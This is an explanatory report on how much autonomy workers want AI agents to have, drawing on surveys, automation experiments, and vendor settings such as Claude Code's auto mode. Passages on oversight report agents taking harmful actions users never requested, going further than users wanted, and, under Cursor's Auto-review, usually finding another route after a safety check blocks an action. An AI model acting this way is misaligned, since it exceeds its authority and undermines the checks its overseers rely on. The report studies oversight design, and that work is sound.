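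*Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) asked workers 33 questions about what each task meant to them, such as whether it made them happy or left them free to decide how to do it. It then used an index derived from patents to identify the tasks AI is likely to affect. Those tasks scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom, while the others scored higher on emotional awareness, meeting in person and building relationships. This goes against the common promise that AI will take over the drudgery and leave people the good parts of their jobs.

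Most of the ratings behind this result came from a language model. Ranjit and colleagues had GPT-4o play the part of workers and rate 10,131 tasks, after checking that its answers were close to the human ones. When they repeated the analysis with human ratings alone, six of the seven differences remained, including those for happiness and freedom, but the one for creativity did not. The differences could also be small, because the researchers counted any of at least a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. An index of patents shows where AI might be used, but not whether an employer has given an agent the task or how much autonomy the agent has.

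They also asked 197 developers how they would design AI systems for the same tasks, and compared their answers with the workers'. This comparison covers the AI's manner, because the developers didn't rate how enjoyable the tasks were. The two groups differed most over politeness, by an average of 1.6 points across 16 sectors. Workers wanted AI to be straightforward, while developers favoured polite systems. In education and social services, workers also wanted more tolerant systems than developers did, probably because those jobs involve many exceptions, such as a student with a good reason for handing in work late. Both groups wanted systems that people can challenge. For a handler who disagrees with the agent about a burst pipe, being able to challenge it may matter more than its tone.

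Ghia and colleagues collected 620 ratings from 202 workers to measure how pointless their tasks felt. They used five statements based on the anthropologist David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs", such as "If I stopped doing this task, nothing important would change". When a task's pointlessness score rose by one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average), the desire to automate it rose by 0.39 points out of five, and the human involvement it seemed to need fell by 0.22 points.

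For pointless tasks, workers wanted agents that were fast, simple and decisive, and cared less about whether the agents could explain their decisions. That is reasonable for the person getting rid of the task, but the tasks that felt most pointless included processing loan applications, and an applicant may care very much why the bank said no. In the insurance office, a handler who finds small claims tedious might happily let the agent run at L5 without giving reasons, and the call-centre worker would then have nothing to tell the customer. Ghia and colleagues also note that a task can feel meaningless to the person doing it and still serve a purpose such as accountability.

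### Work compared with private life

Wheeler and colleagues ran their survey between April and July 2026, on people who had already used AI. Each person judged nine scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life, which gave 2,601 answers in total. The main question was how much of the task they wanted AI to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it):

| Area | Average | Wanted AI to do all of it |
|---|---|---|
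| Travel | 2.40 | 21.1% |
| Communication | 2.37 | 25.3% |
| Workplace and professional support | 1.96 | 11.1% |
| Medicine and physical health | 1.95 | 10.4% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 10.0% |

People were about as cautious with work as with their health, although the gap between work and travel was less than half a point. The typical respondent would still pay $15 once for an automated version of a workplace task, more than in any other area. The scenarios described an assistant that respondents might choose and pay for themselves, and they might answer differently about one their employer had chosen.

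Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of how much automation people wanted. For each extra point of trust on a five-point scale, they wanted 0.47 points more automation. They also wanted more if they had used AI for the task before or expected to save money, and less if they worried that their life would become less fulfilling. The survey can't show whether trust came first, since people may trust agents because they already like handing things over. But if trust does make people want more automation, staff who ask for low autonomy in an agent's first month may ask for more a year later, or for less after a bad mistake.

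Wheeler and colleagues also asked people to describe in their own words how they wanted the AI to work. Of 2,156 usable answers, 66.2% described help or collaboration, 48.0% described the AI carrying out the task itself, and 25.6% described both. One person wanted it to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes", which is close to L4. Wheeler and colleagues call this "bounded autonomy" and treat it as what people typically want. Their count gives weaker support for that, because only 8.8% of the answers explicitly included a right to review, approve or override, though other people may have taken that right for granted. The question also went only to people who wanted the AI to do at least part of the task, so the firmest objectors were not asked.

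### People who already work with agents

The surveys so far asked people to imagine an agent, but by 2026 many software developers were already using them. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April for *Agents on a leash* (2026). It found that 59% used agents at work, up from 31% a year earlier. Even so, 63% rarely or never let an agent run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked agents from making changes to a system without approval.

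These figures describe what people do, which isn't necessarily what they want. A developer may block unapproved changes because she distrusts the agent or because her employer's security team insists. The respondents came from 177 countries, according to SecurityBrief's *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (2026), but they were volunteers. Stack Overflow's *Human input needed* (2026) had invited anyone interested to take part, and people with strong views on agents were probably more likely to do so. Records of the settings users choose are better evidence of behaviour. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) examined one such record, of 250,000 chatbot conversations, and found that people mostly led the work themselves, though chatbots give them less opportunity than agents do to let the AI lead.

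Developers' concern about agents is falling as use grows. In one year, the share who strongly agreed that accuracy was a barrier to using them fell from 57% to 47%, and the share for security fell from 56% to 44%. A 2025 survey would already be a poor guide to what developers accept now, and WORKBank may be too.

Readers of a technology newsletter were far more cautious. *85% Reject an AI Boss* (Meyers, 2026), published on eWeek, reports a July poll in which 72.8% said that an agent on their work computer should only make suggestions while they clicked the buttons themselves. Only 3.5% would give it broad access and approve just the sensitive actions. The wording of the questions and the mix of respondents may each explain part of the contrast with Stack Overflow. These respondents were also volunteers, and many may never have worked with an agent.

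### Turning wishes into a benchmark

AI companies improve their models partly by testing them on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. Most workplace benchmarks use tasks chosen for their economic value. For *JobBench*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) chose tasks that workers want automated. They took occupations with an average automation desire above 3 in WORKBank, ranked them by total wages, and kept 35. From those occupations, they used only tasks that also scored above 3.

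The result was 130 tests. Reporters, for example, said they wanted help checking facts against reference material, so one test gives the agent several years of water-quality data and official guidance. The agent must work out which communities are at risk and notice when its sources conflict. Graders check about 36 points per task, grouped into chains of reasoning. A chain earns credit only if every point in it is right, so an agent gets none for reaching the correct figure by a wrong inference.

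In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code scored 45.9% on the harder half of the tests, the best result among 36 combinations of model and software. GPT-5.5 scored 42.7%, and no model outside the Claude and GPT families scored above 19%. Agents still failed at most of the work that people would most like to hand over.

Li and colleagues present JobBench as a way to help workers instead of replacing them, but the method only partly delivers this. It ranks occupations by total wages, so economic value still plays a part. More importantly, every agent works alone for up to an hour with nobody to consult, which is L5. WORKBank's workers said they would like an AI system to do these tasks if it could do them completely. A high JobBench score would show that it can, but not that workers want to be absent while it does. A reporter might want the agent to check every figure and then show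 her the three that look odd. JobBench gives developers no reason to build that, because an agent that stops to ask a question just loses time.

A company could also use a high score to cut jobs. A payroll clerk who rates a task 5 is saying she would like to spend the time on something else, but her employer decides whether she can.

### Who got to answer, and what it cost them

WORKBank gives fairly good coverage of workers who would use an agent for a task and workers who would lose the task to it. It leaves out other affected workers because respondents rated only tasks they had done themselves. For example, a call-centre worker could say whether she wanted an agent to answer the phone, but she would not have been asked whether an agent should refuse claims, even though she has to explain the refusals.

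People who might take orders from AI seem to be the most opposed. Meyers reports a Quinnipiac University poll from March 2026 in which 80% of 1,397 US adults were unwilling to work under an AI supervisor that assigned their tasks and schedules. In *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025), workers considered agents that stand in for a particular manager. They were open to using them for administrative chores, but wanted the agents to gain autonomy in stages and wanted explicit agreements on where a company may use them. The insurer's agent books inspections for the loss adjusters, who might well ask for the same.

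Survey respondents also don't have to live with the consequences of their answers. A handler can choose H4 on a website without seeing her queue grow, and she can offer the agent her dullest task without risking her job. Even so, Shao and colleagues acknowledge that workers may hold back honest views because they fear for their jobs or suspect that someone is watching. Lee also objects that preference studies record what people want AI to do, but not what happens once they have to work within the rules that come with it. A handler may want the agent to settle small claims, then change her mind when her manager raises her daily target to match.

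The academic surveys didn't include a question about who should set the autonomy level, and knowing what workers want doesn't answer that question. If 80% of an insurer's claims handlers wanted to approve an agent's refusals, the insurer could let them do so and still maintain that the choice was its own to make.

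## Experiments in which people control the level of automation

Long before AI agents existed, psychologists used simulated cockpits and control rooms to study whether choosing the level of automation affects how well people work, how tiring they find the job, and whether they use the machine at all. Having some control seems to make people more willing to use a machine, but it doesn't reliably improve their work.

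### Which part of the job to automate

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguished the type of automation from its level. The type is the part of the work the machine does: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, or carrying out the decision. The level is how much control the machine has over that part, from offering no help to acting alone and ignoring the human. They wanted to give designers an objective basis for choosing what to automate and how far. They also warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it.

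An insurer's AI agent could have a different level of autonomy for each part of a burst-pipe claim. It might check the invoice against the policy by itself, leave the decision to a handler, and then send the letter and payment without asking again. Handlers who object to automatic refusals may want to limit the agent's autonomy only for the decision. If one level applied to the whole claim, they would have to check the invoice too.

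### Switching by hand and switching automatically

Under *adaptable* automation, the person doing the work changes the level of automation. *What to Automate* (2013) gives the example of an aircraft's autopilot, which the pilot can adjust at any time. Under *adaptive* automation, the system can change the level as well, for instance when it detects that the person is overloaded.

*A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, by Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, reports two experiments funded by NASA. Students did three flight-related tasks at once: they watched for system failures, kept two tanks near a set level, and did a tracking task that a computer could take over. In the first experiment, with 40 students, half wore electrodes, and the computer took over the tracking or handed it back depending on how engaged their brain activity suggested they were. In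 the second, which had 36 students after exclusions, half could press a button to automate the tracking for ten seconds.

Each student who controlled the switches had a partner who got the same sequence of switches but had no influence on it. Because both partners got the same amount of automation, comparing them separates the effect of control from the effect of automation. In the second experiment, having control increased both workload and error. The students with the button rated their workload at 73.5 on average, compared with 60.5 for their partners, and their average error on the tanks was 183, compared with 128.

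Bailey and colleagues also compared the button-pressers with the students whose brain activity had controlled the switching. They found no significant difference in performance, but the second group reported 20% less workload. They attribute this to the extra task of deciding when to ask for help. Most students with the button avoided that task by hardly using it, and left the tracking automated only about 7% of the time.

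The groups were small and made up of students, and the button may have been an unfair test of user control. The help lasted only ten seconds, so anyone who wanted more had to keep pressing the button while the other two tasks continued. A claims handler who sets her agent to L3 once and leaves it there doesn't have to do this. The button was more like an approval prompt, which also interrupts people repeatedly with small decisions.

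User control did slightly better in a longer simulation of an industrial process. Thirty-six people trained for three hours and then worked for four, partly under loud noise. Those who set the level of automation themselves performed about as well as those whose system set it for them, but they managed the process more actively and felt more confident. They also reported less workload, fatigue and anxiety than people whose system changed the level based on their performance, perhaps because it is tiring to work with a machine that steps in whenever performance drops.

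People who can choose among many levels of automation tend to pick one and stay there. *How operators make use of wide-choice adaptable automation* (2017) pooled five experiments with 154 people, who could choose among up to six levels. About 95% used one level more than half the time, usually an intermediate one. Most rarely switched, and when they did, they moved in small steps. An insurer that let its claims handlers choose might therefore be able to plan around fairly stable settings, although the volunteers didn't face a backlog of claims, which could affect how people choose.

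Full autonomy was unpopular in other settings too. *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) cites an experiment by Alan and colleagues in which software could switch people's electricity tariffs for them. Half of the participants made the software semi-autonomous, the rest left it at the lowest level of autonomy, and nobody chose full autonomy. In *Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (2026), people choosing levels of autonomy for an agent in a car most often chose to do the task themselves (575 selections) or to let the system do it with their approval (534).

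The level of autonomy may also matter less than one would expect. In the main experiment of *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration*, 50 people sorted documents and books in a simulated office with an AI partner. Four groups of ten had a partner with a fixed level of autonomy, and a fifth had one that adjusted its level to the situation. Teams with the adjusting partner scored highest, averaging 220 points, and teams whose partner mainly asked what to do scored lowest, averaging 197. None of the differences in total score was statistically significant, but with only ten people per group, the experiment could detect only large effects.

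*Teaming with Technology*, a review of recent research, concludes that adaptive automation reliably reduces workload and moderately improves performance. People's trust in it is healthier if they can see why the level changed and can quickly overrule the change. For example, an insurer's agent could drop from L4 to L2 whenever a photograph is unclear, and the handler could raise it again. However, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that letting operators choose how much the system showed them about its workings didn't make their use of it more accurate than a fixed setting did.

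### A small amount of control over an algorithm

People often stop using a forecasting formula after seeing it make mistakes, even if their own guesses are worse. Psychologists call this *algorithm aversion*. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether giving people some control would reduce it.

Researchers asked 288 people in a university laboratory to predict how 20 high-school students had ranked in a maths test, based on nine facts about each student. Participants could use a statistical model, and the researchers told them truthfully that it was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Accurate forecasts earned a bonus of up to $5, so people lost money if they rejected a model that predicted better than they did.

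When people had to either accept the model's forecasts unchanged or rely entirely on their own, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each of its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts, 73% did. The groups that could make changes forecast more accurately and earned more because more of their members used the model, not because they were better forecasters.

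In a second experiment, with 816 people online, Dietvorst and colleagues varied how much control people had:

| Largest adjustment allowed | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

The last three figures don't differ significantly, so people seem to have wanted some control but not to have cared much about the amount. Those who could move a forecast by at most 2 percentiles moved it by 1.33 on average. Supplementary experiments replicated both findings, one with a different forecasting task and the other with limits on how many forecasts people could overrule.

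A third experiment, with 818 people, tested whether the effect persists after people gain experience. Participants made ten forecasts by an assigned method, learned how they had done, and then chose a method for ten more. Those who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied and more likely to choose an algorithm again. Limiting the adjustments barely reduced satisfaction and led to better forecasts later.

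This is more encouraging for employers than for staff. An employer who wants staff to accept an AI agent might only need to give them a modest right to correct it. If people are as content with corrections of up to 2 percentiles as with corrections of up to 10, an insurer could win almost as much acceptance by giving its claims handlers a nearly useless control as by giving them a real one. Workers who are happy with their agent's settings may therefore have very little influence over them.

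Limiting people's adjustments also helped because the model was better at the task than they were. If an agent misreads photographs that a handler would understand, tightly limiting her corrections would preserve its mistakes. Not everybody distrusts algorithms, either. Wheeler and colleagues cite experiments in which people gave an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's. In others they cite, people relied on algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective. Handlers might accept an agent's arithmetic but not its opinion that a customer is lying.

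### Intervening in an agent's work

An AI agent gives people more to control than a forecast does, because it makes a plan and then carries it out. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people supervised an agent in six simulated tasks. Some could edit the agent's plan before it began, some could approve or change each step, some could do both, and some could do neither. The researchers assigned people to these groups, so the experiment measures the effect of being involved, not the effect of choosing how involved to be.

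The table gives the share of tasks that ended with the correct result:

| Task | No involvement | Steps only | Plan only | Plan and steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Change an alarm | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
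| Average | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Involvement helped most where the agent made mistakes that people could fix. In the currency task, the agent's plan combined two transactions into one step, so it always missed one unless somebody split the step. In the trip task, the plan was fine but the agent often chose an unsuitable itinerary, and people who checked each step could correct that choice. The alarm plan was correct from the start, and editing it made the results significantly worse. Across all six tasks, the differences in accuracy between the groups weren't significant.

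Participants also had trouble telling good plans from bad ones. The researchers asked them whether they trusted each plan, and their answers were right about half the time in every group. The agent started with three good plans and three flawed ones, so participants could have done about as well by trusting every plan. Being involved didn't improve their judgement, and it added to their workload. Editing plans made the work more mentally demanding and frustrating, and approving steps took more effort.

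The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models. A better agent would presumably produce fewer flawed plans, so people would have fewer to fix and more good ones that they could make worse. Its remaining mistakes might also be harder to notice. In the insurance office, this is a reason to involve handlers in the kinds of claims where the agent has a record of failing, and to let it work alone on those it handles well. The right level of autonomy could then differ between claims for burst pipes and storm damage, even for the same handler.

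### Choosing to use AI, and having to

*When Less Is More* (2026) examined a workplace where the employer set a target for how much employees used an AI tool. The researchers could see the text and time of every query, so they could tell useful work from queries that merely filled the quota. After the employer lowered the target, staff used the tool less but for better purposes, and sales went up.

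That is evidence against a high quota, but not against every instruction from management. *When Less Is More* concludes that a target can get people to try a tool they would otherwise ignore, and that employers should revise the target as they learn how staff respond. By analogy, an insurer that ordered its handlers to run 80% of claims at L5 might find them choosing trivial claims to meet the quota. If it asked them to try L5 for a month and then lowered the requirement, it might learn where they found L5 useful.

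Workers may not choose freely even when the employer leaves the choice to them. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports an experiment in which people sorted items into categories with the help of AI recommendations. Those who had no reason to think human resources would see their use of AI relied on it 30.5% of the time. Those whose use was visible to a human resources specialist relied on it about a seventh less and got more answers wrong, even though the specialist could also see their accuracy. The effect lasted through all 50 rounds.

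An office that lets each handler set the agent's level of autonomy would therefore have to consider who can see the setting. Managers who compare output may push her towards more autonomy, but she may choose less for fear of looking lazy or replaceable. The office could show managers the agent's errors at each level without naming the handlers who chose it, though managers would still need a way to investigate an individual claim.

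Choosing how much to delegate may also affect what people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers randomly chose who got AI help but let those people use it as they liked. In one, by Shen and Tamkin, software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz than those who learned without it, and didn't finish significantly faster. Engineers who engaged with the AI's answers tended to keep what they learned, while those who delegated the work to it lost more. In trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants, AI improved people's immediate results but harmed their later work without it, mainly among those who asked for solutions instead of hints.

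These results suggest that a new claims handler who chooses L5 may never learn to judge a claim. They don't prove it, because the learners who asked for hints may already have been stronger or more motivated. An insurer could measure the effect of choosing by copying the method of Bailey and colleagues. It would let half of its trainees choose their level, give each of the others the same level as a partner who chose, and after six months compare how the partners do on a test without the agent. To learn how each level affects skill, the insurer would have to assign levels at random.

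### Catching one dangerous command

Approval prompts keep a person in control of an agent only if the person reads them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on whether people do. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with its coding agent. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Nothing harmful would have run if they had approved the command.

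Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The company compared this with auto mode, in which an automated check reviews each action instead of the user. The check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It stopped 800 that testers had approved and missed only 6 that testers had refused. Using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to just 89.6%, assuming that the testers behaved the same way.

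People also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout.

The testers weren't working on their own projects. A programmer whose own files are at risk might read more carefully, so 13.6% could be too low for ordinary use. Anthropic also sells the product and published the results to explain why it was changing the default. Still, its records of real use show that users approve 97% of prompts, which suggests that inattention isn't confined to paid testers. But most prompts are harmless, so people who read them carefully would also approve most of them.

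Real sessions showed a similar pattern, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users can choose between these modes, so the sessions may have differed in other ways, such as how risky the work was.

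This is strong evidence against asking a person to approve every step. If the claims handler with 200 refusals a day did no better than the testers late in their sessions, she would stop about one wrong refusal in 20 and approve the other 19, which would give customers little protection. If a union wins workers the right to approve each action, the main effect may therefore be that workers are blamed for the mistakes they miss.

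All the testers in the experiment got prompts, and the result measures how well they paid attention to them. None of the testers chose the level of automation, so the result is not evidence against letting workers choose it. People choose a level less often than they respond to prompts, and they can take time to think and consult records of the agent's errors. Workers who had seen the experiment might well choose the automated check.

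People seem to take larger questions more seriously. When Claude Code presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for individual prompts. They may reject plans because they want something different rather than because they have spotted a danger, but either way they are exercising a choice. Handlers could decide once a month which kinds of refusal the agent may send, instead of clicking on each one.

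They could also require approval in only a few cases. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025), one version of an agent sent messages automatically but waited for the user when it detected potentially sensitive information. The insurer's agent could hold for approval any refusals of claims above £1,000, or those based on an unclear photograph. A handler who gets ten such files a day has time to read them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

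An automated check may not work as well on insurance claims as on computer commands, because a letter that wrongly refuses a claim looks much like one that rightly refuses it, while a command that deletes a database looks dangerous. Before the staff choose a level of automation, the insurer could add some deliberately wrong refusals to the queue, stop them from reaching customers, and count how many the handlers and the automated check each catch. It should show the staff both figures. The people in Dietvorst's experiments knew the model's average error but not their own, and most relied on their own judgment when they had to choose between using the model unchanged and not using it.

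## Who sets the level in agents now in use

A vendor can raise an agent's autonomy level for most of its users with one update. Anthropic did this in August 2026 with Claude Code, its coding agent. Until then, new users had to approve nearly everything the agent did beyond reading files. New sessions now start in auto mode, where an automated check replaces the user's approval. Users and employers can change the setting, but many will keep the default.

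### How the default changed

Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code on 24 March as a preview for the Team plan, and opened it to all users on 10 July (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). At first, an administrator had to approve auto mode before staff could use it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. By the autumn, administrators who didn't want their staff to start in auto mode had to change the setting.

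| 2026 | Starting mode in Claude Code | Who has to act to change it |
|---|---|---|
| From 24 March | Manual approval | An administrator, to allow auto mode on the Team plan |
| From 10 July | Manual approval | A user, to turn on auto mode |
| From 14 August | Auto mode on individual and Team plans, manual approval on Enterprise | On individual and Team plans, a user or administrator, to restore manual approval |
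| Current versions | Auto mode on every plan | A user or administrator, to restore manual approval |

People who had chosen a different default kept it, though some got one message asking whether they wanted to switch. In late October, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in most of its other apps, on the same individual and Team plans.

The new default suits some users better than others. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test of an early version of the check on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. The check missed 17% of them. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who approved every action carefully, and recommended it mainly to those who had turned off the prompts. It has since strengthened the check, which did far better than the paid testers. Still, someone who reads every prompt may be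 better off with manual approval, and can return to it by pressing Shift and Tab.

According to Anthropic's current documentation, auto mode also nudges the agent to keep working without stopping to ask for clarification, unless the user's instructions rely on the agent asking. A user who only wants fewer approval prompts therefore also gets an agent that consults her less. Turning the mode on is easy, because when the agent asks to run a command, one of the answers both approves the command and switches the session to auto mode.

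Auto mode is now also the starting mode on the Enterprise plan for large organisations, where it was optional in August. Sessions still start with manual approval in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American law on health privacy, but users there can switch to auto mode.

The Enterprise default is different for Claude Cowork, an agent in Anthropic's desktop app that works with a user's files and browser. An insurance office would be more likely to give claims handlers this agent than a coding tool. Anthropic provides one setting for whether staff may use automatic approval and another for whether new tasks start with it. On Enterprise plans the first is on by default and the second is off, so a handler would start by approving actions herself but could switch to automatic approval unless her employer removed the option.

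### What an employer can lock

An administrator can install what Anthropic calls managed settings on every employee's computer, and these override nearly anything the employees set. The administrator can choose a starting mode, which employees may then change, or remove auto mode from the menu, which also takes any current session out of that mode. The administrator can also remove the mode that skips almost all checks, forbid particular actions in every mode, and require a prompt for others even in auto mode.

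In practice, this is an autonomy cap set by the employer. The employer could use the same controls to enforce a cap agreed with staff. On the Enterprise plan, it can also give groups of employees different settings, so trainees could have a lower cap than experienced colleagues.

For a few settings, the stricter choice applies, whether the administrator or the user makes it. For example, while the agent is planning, the automated check can review its commands in place of the user, but only if neither the administrator nor the user has turned this off. Either can therefore veto more autonomy. A similar rule for a whole department could let its elected representatives do the same, without letting them raise the level against the employer's wishes.

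All of this assumes someone is at a keyboard. A company can also use Anthropic's software kit to build an agent that runs on its own. If the company sets no mode, the agent starts with manual approval and can take actions that need permission only if the company has provided for approval in its rules or code. At the insurance office, the handler would have no mode to switch, and whoever wrote those rules would set the level for refusals, presumably on a manager's instructions.

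### Garner Health

Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees through managed settings. According to Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, the company had introduced Claude Code in every department in February 2026 and connected it to its customer and data systems. Garner encourages employees to spend about two hours a week automating the most repetitive parts of their jobs.

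Evan Magnussen, who manages Garner's platform engineering, said employees saw auto mode as "a weight off their shoulders". That may well be true, since somebody previously had to maintain long lists of approved commands by hand. But he was describing other people's feelings in a customer story published by the vendor, which quotes no other Garner employee.

Magnussen himself changed the default so that auto mode would not approve messages to other people, because he doesn't like the agent to act for him when he communicates with someone. Teams working on Garner's core intellectual property also adjusted what the check would allow. A salesperson can switch modes too, but probably knows less about how to write rules for the check.

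Engineers at two other companies make similar exceptions. Kai Zhou, at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his own coding but reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' work before they go out. Chad Kunsman, at the payroll software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens," and he checks each action by hand when the agent is working on live systems.

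These engineers gave the agent less autonomy where it dealt with other people or where a mistake would be expensive. Refusing a customer's insurance claim meets both conditions. Three satisfied customers chosen by a vendor can't represent all users, but they show that people who like high autonomy may still want exceptions.

### Cursor and GitHub Copilot

Cursor, a rival coding tool, has made much the same change. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes Cursor's Auto-review mode, which uses a small model to check actions that existing rules don't cover. The model blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and the agent then usually finds another way to proceed without asking the user. About 7% of chats include at least one interruption.

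Cursor made Auto-review the default only for new users and left existing users to turn it on. Anthropic also changed the default for existing users who hadn't set a preference. Cursor's approach is better for people who rely on approval prompts and may not notice when the prompts stop. However, new employees have no old setting to keep, so the difference would soon disappear in an office with high turnover.

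GitHub has given employers more control over its coding agent, Copilot. In June, it announced that a company's administrators could stop the command-line tool and the editor from skipping permission prompts automatically (*Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls*, 2026). The restriction applies to everyone who uses Copilot through the company's account.

### What users choose when they can

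Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code's logs covers a period when manual approval was still the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the agent's work between a user's message and the agent's next stop. The most common reason for interrupting was to correct the agent or supply missing technical information (32%). Anthropic concludes that people keep supervising as they gain experience, but move from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

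That is plausible, but the figures have other possible explanations. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. Most people who disliked working with the agent will have stopped long before their 750th session, so the experienced group contains more people who trust it. Even this group left about 91% of turns uninterrupted. Some were no doubt watching closely and saw nothing wrong, while others were not watching at all.

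By June 2026 many users had found other ways to avoid prompts. In the figures Anthropic published with the August change, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Of all these users, 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed programs that could in practice run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips nearly all checks.

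Many people who were officially approving the agent's actions had therefore already allowed it to do nearly everything. Auto mode ignores their broadest permission rules, so more of their agent's actions were checked under the new default. Colleagues who had been reading each prompt instead had a machine take over a decision they used to make.

These figures matter for workers who want a low cap on autonomy. Gusto adopted auto mode partly because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards skipping the checks entirely. If a union negotiated an approval prompt for every action, some of its members might look for a way around it. The employer could block the workarounds, but the union would then be asking management to police its members. A cap that allows an automated check instead of a prompt for routine actions would probably be easier to keep.

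Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action an agent takes, because that would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but its logs support this argument in the case of programmers. The logs aren't evidence for leaving workers out of the decision about which actions a person should approve.

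### Why programmers are a poor guide to other workers

A programmer who uses an agent gets both the benefit and much of the trouble. If it breaks her code while working unsupervised, she may spend the afternoon fixing it, and she can then choose a lower level. She therefore takes at least some of the trouble into account when she sets the level. In the insurance office, a claims handler who lets the agent refuse claims on its own gets through her queue sooner, but the call-centre worker gets the complaints. The handler's choice could make the office worse off even if it looks sensible in a log.

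Programmers can also check an agent's work more easily, because they can test software, compare versions and review changes before releasing them. Anthropic points out that in law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's output may take considerable effort, so trust may develop more slowly there. A claims handler has no similar test for a refusal letter. To find out whether the letter is right, she may have to assess the claim again, which would remove much of the reason for using the agent.

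Most of the available evidence comes from programming. Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and almost half were for software engineering. No other field accounted for more than a few per cent. About 73% of the actions appeared to involve a person, but this is an upper estimate, because the model used to classify the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. People seemed to be involved less often in the most complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest (87%).

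Some people who use coding agents are not programmers. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and inferred the user's occupation in roughly 70% of them. In sessions that produced code, the success rate for each of the ten largest occupational groups was within seven percentage points of the rate for computing jobs. Knowledge of the task mattered more than occupation. Novices had a clearly successful session 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge.

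This is moderately good news for workers who want a say, because it suggests that a person doesn't have to be a programmer to direct an agent well. But a lawyer who builds a tool for checking contracts has chosen to build it, so she is more like a programmer than like a clerk whose employer has bought an agent to do the clerk's work.

The same study found that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only about 20% of those about how to do it. This division suits software fairly well, because the user can often judge the result without caring how the agent got there. It could go badly wrong with insurance claims. The handler might decide that the office should settle all burst-pipe claims by Friday and leave the agent to interpret "gradual damage" in the policy, even though that interpretation determines which customers get paid.

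### Workers who did not choose

Many workers use or answer for AI systems that someone else set up. Lee and two co-authors interviewed 16 such workers in the United States, in sessions of about 90 minutes at their workplaces. Not all of the systems, which included loan-approval and shift-scheduling software, would count as AI agents, but several had already taken over decisions that people used to make. AI appears in three roles in the interviews.

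As an *assistant*, AI advised six doctors, who still made the final decision and were responsible for it. They mostly wanted help judging when to trust its advice. One radiologist wanted the software to warn him when scan quality might have affected its reading. Experienced doctors preferred a brief signal, while trainees needed fuller explanations to learn from.

As an *arbiter*, AI approved or refused loans, and five bank employees had to tell the customers. "Even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it," one said. Another had seen the system approve one friend's loan and refuse another's, although their situations were very similar, and he couldn't tell them why. Two branch managers described applicants who had gone bankrupt after a medical problem or a natural disaster, but the managers had little opportunity to add that information to the system.

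The call-centre worker in the insurance office is in almost the same position as these bank employees, who wanted reasons they could pass on, advice on what a customer could change, and a way to correct a decision that had missed something important. An employer could provide all of this without lowering the software's autonomy level.

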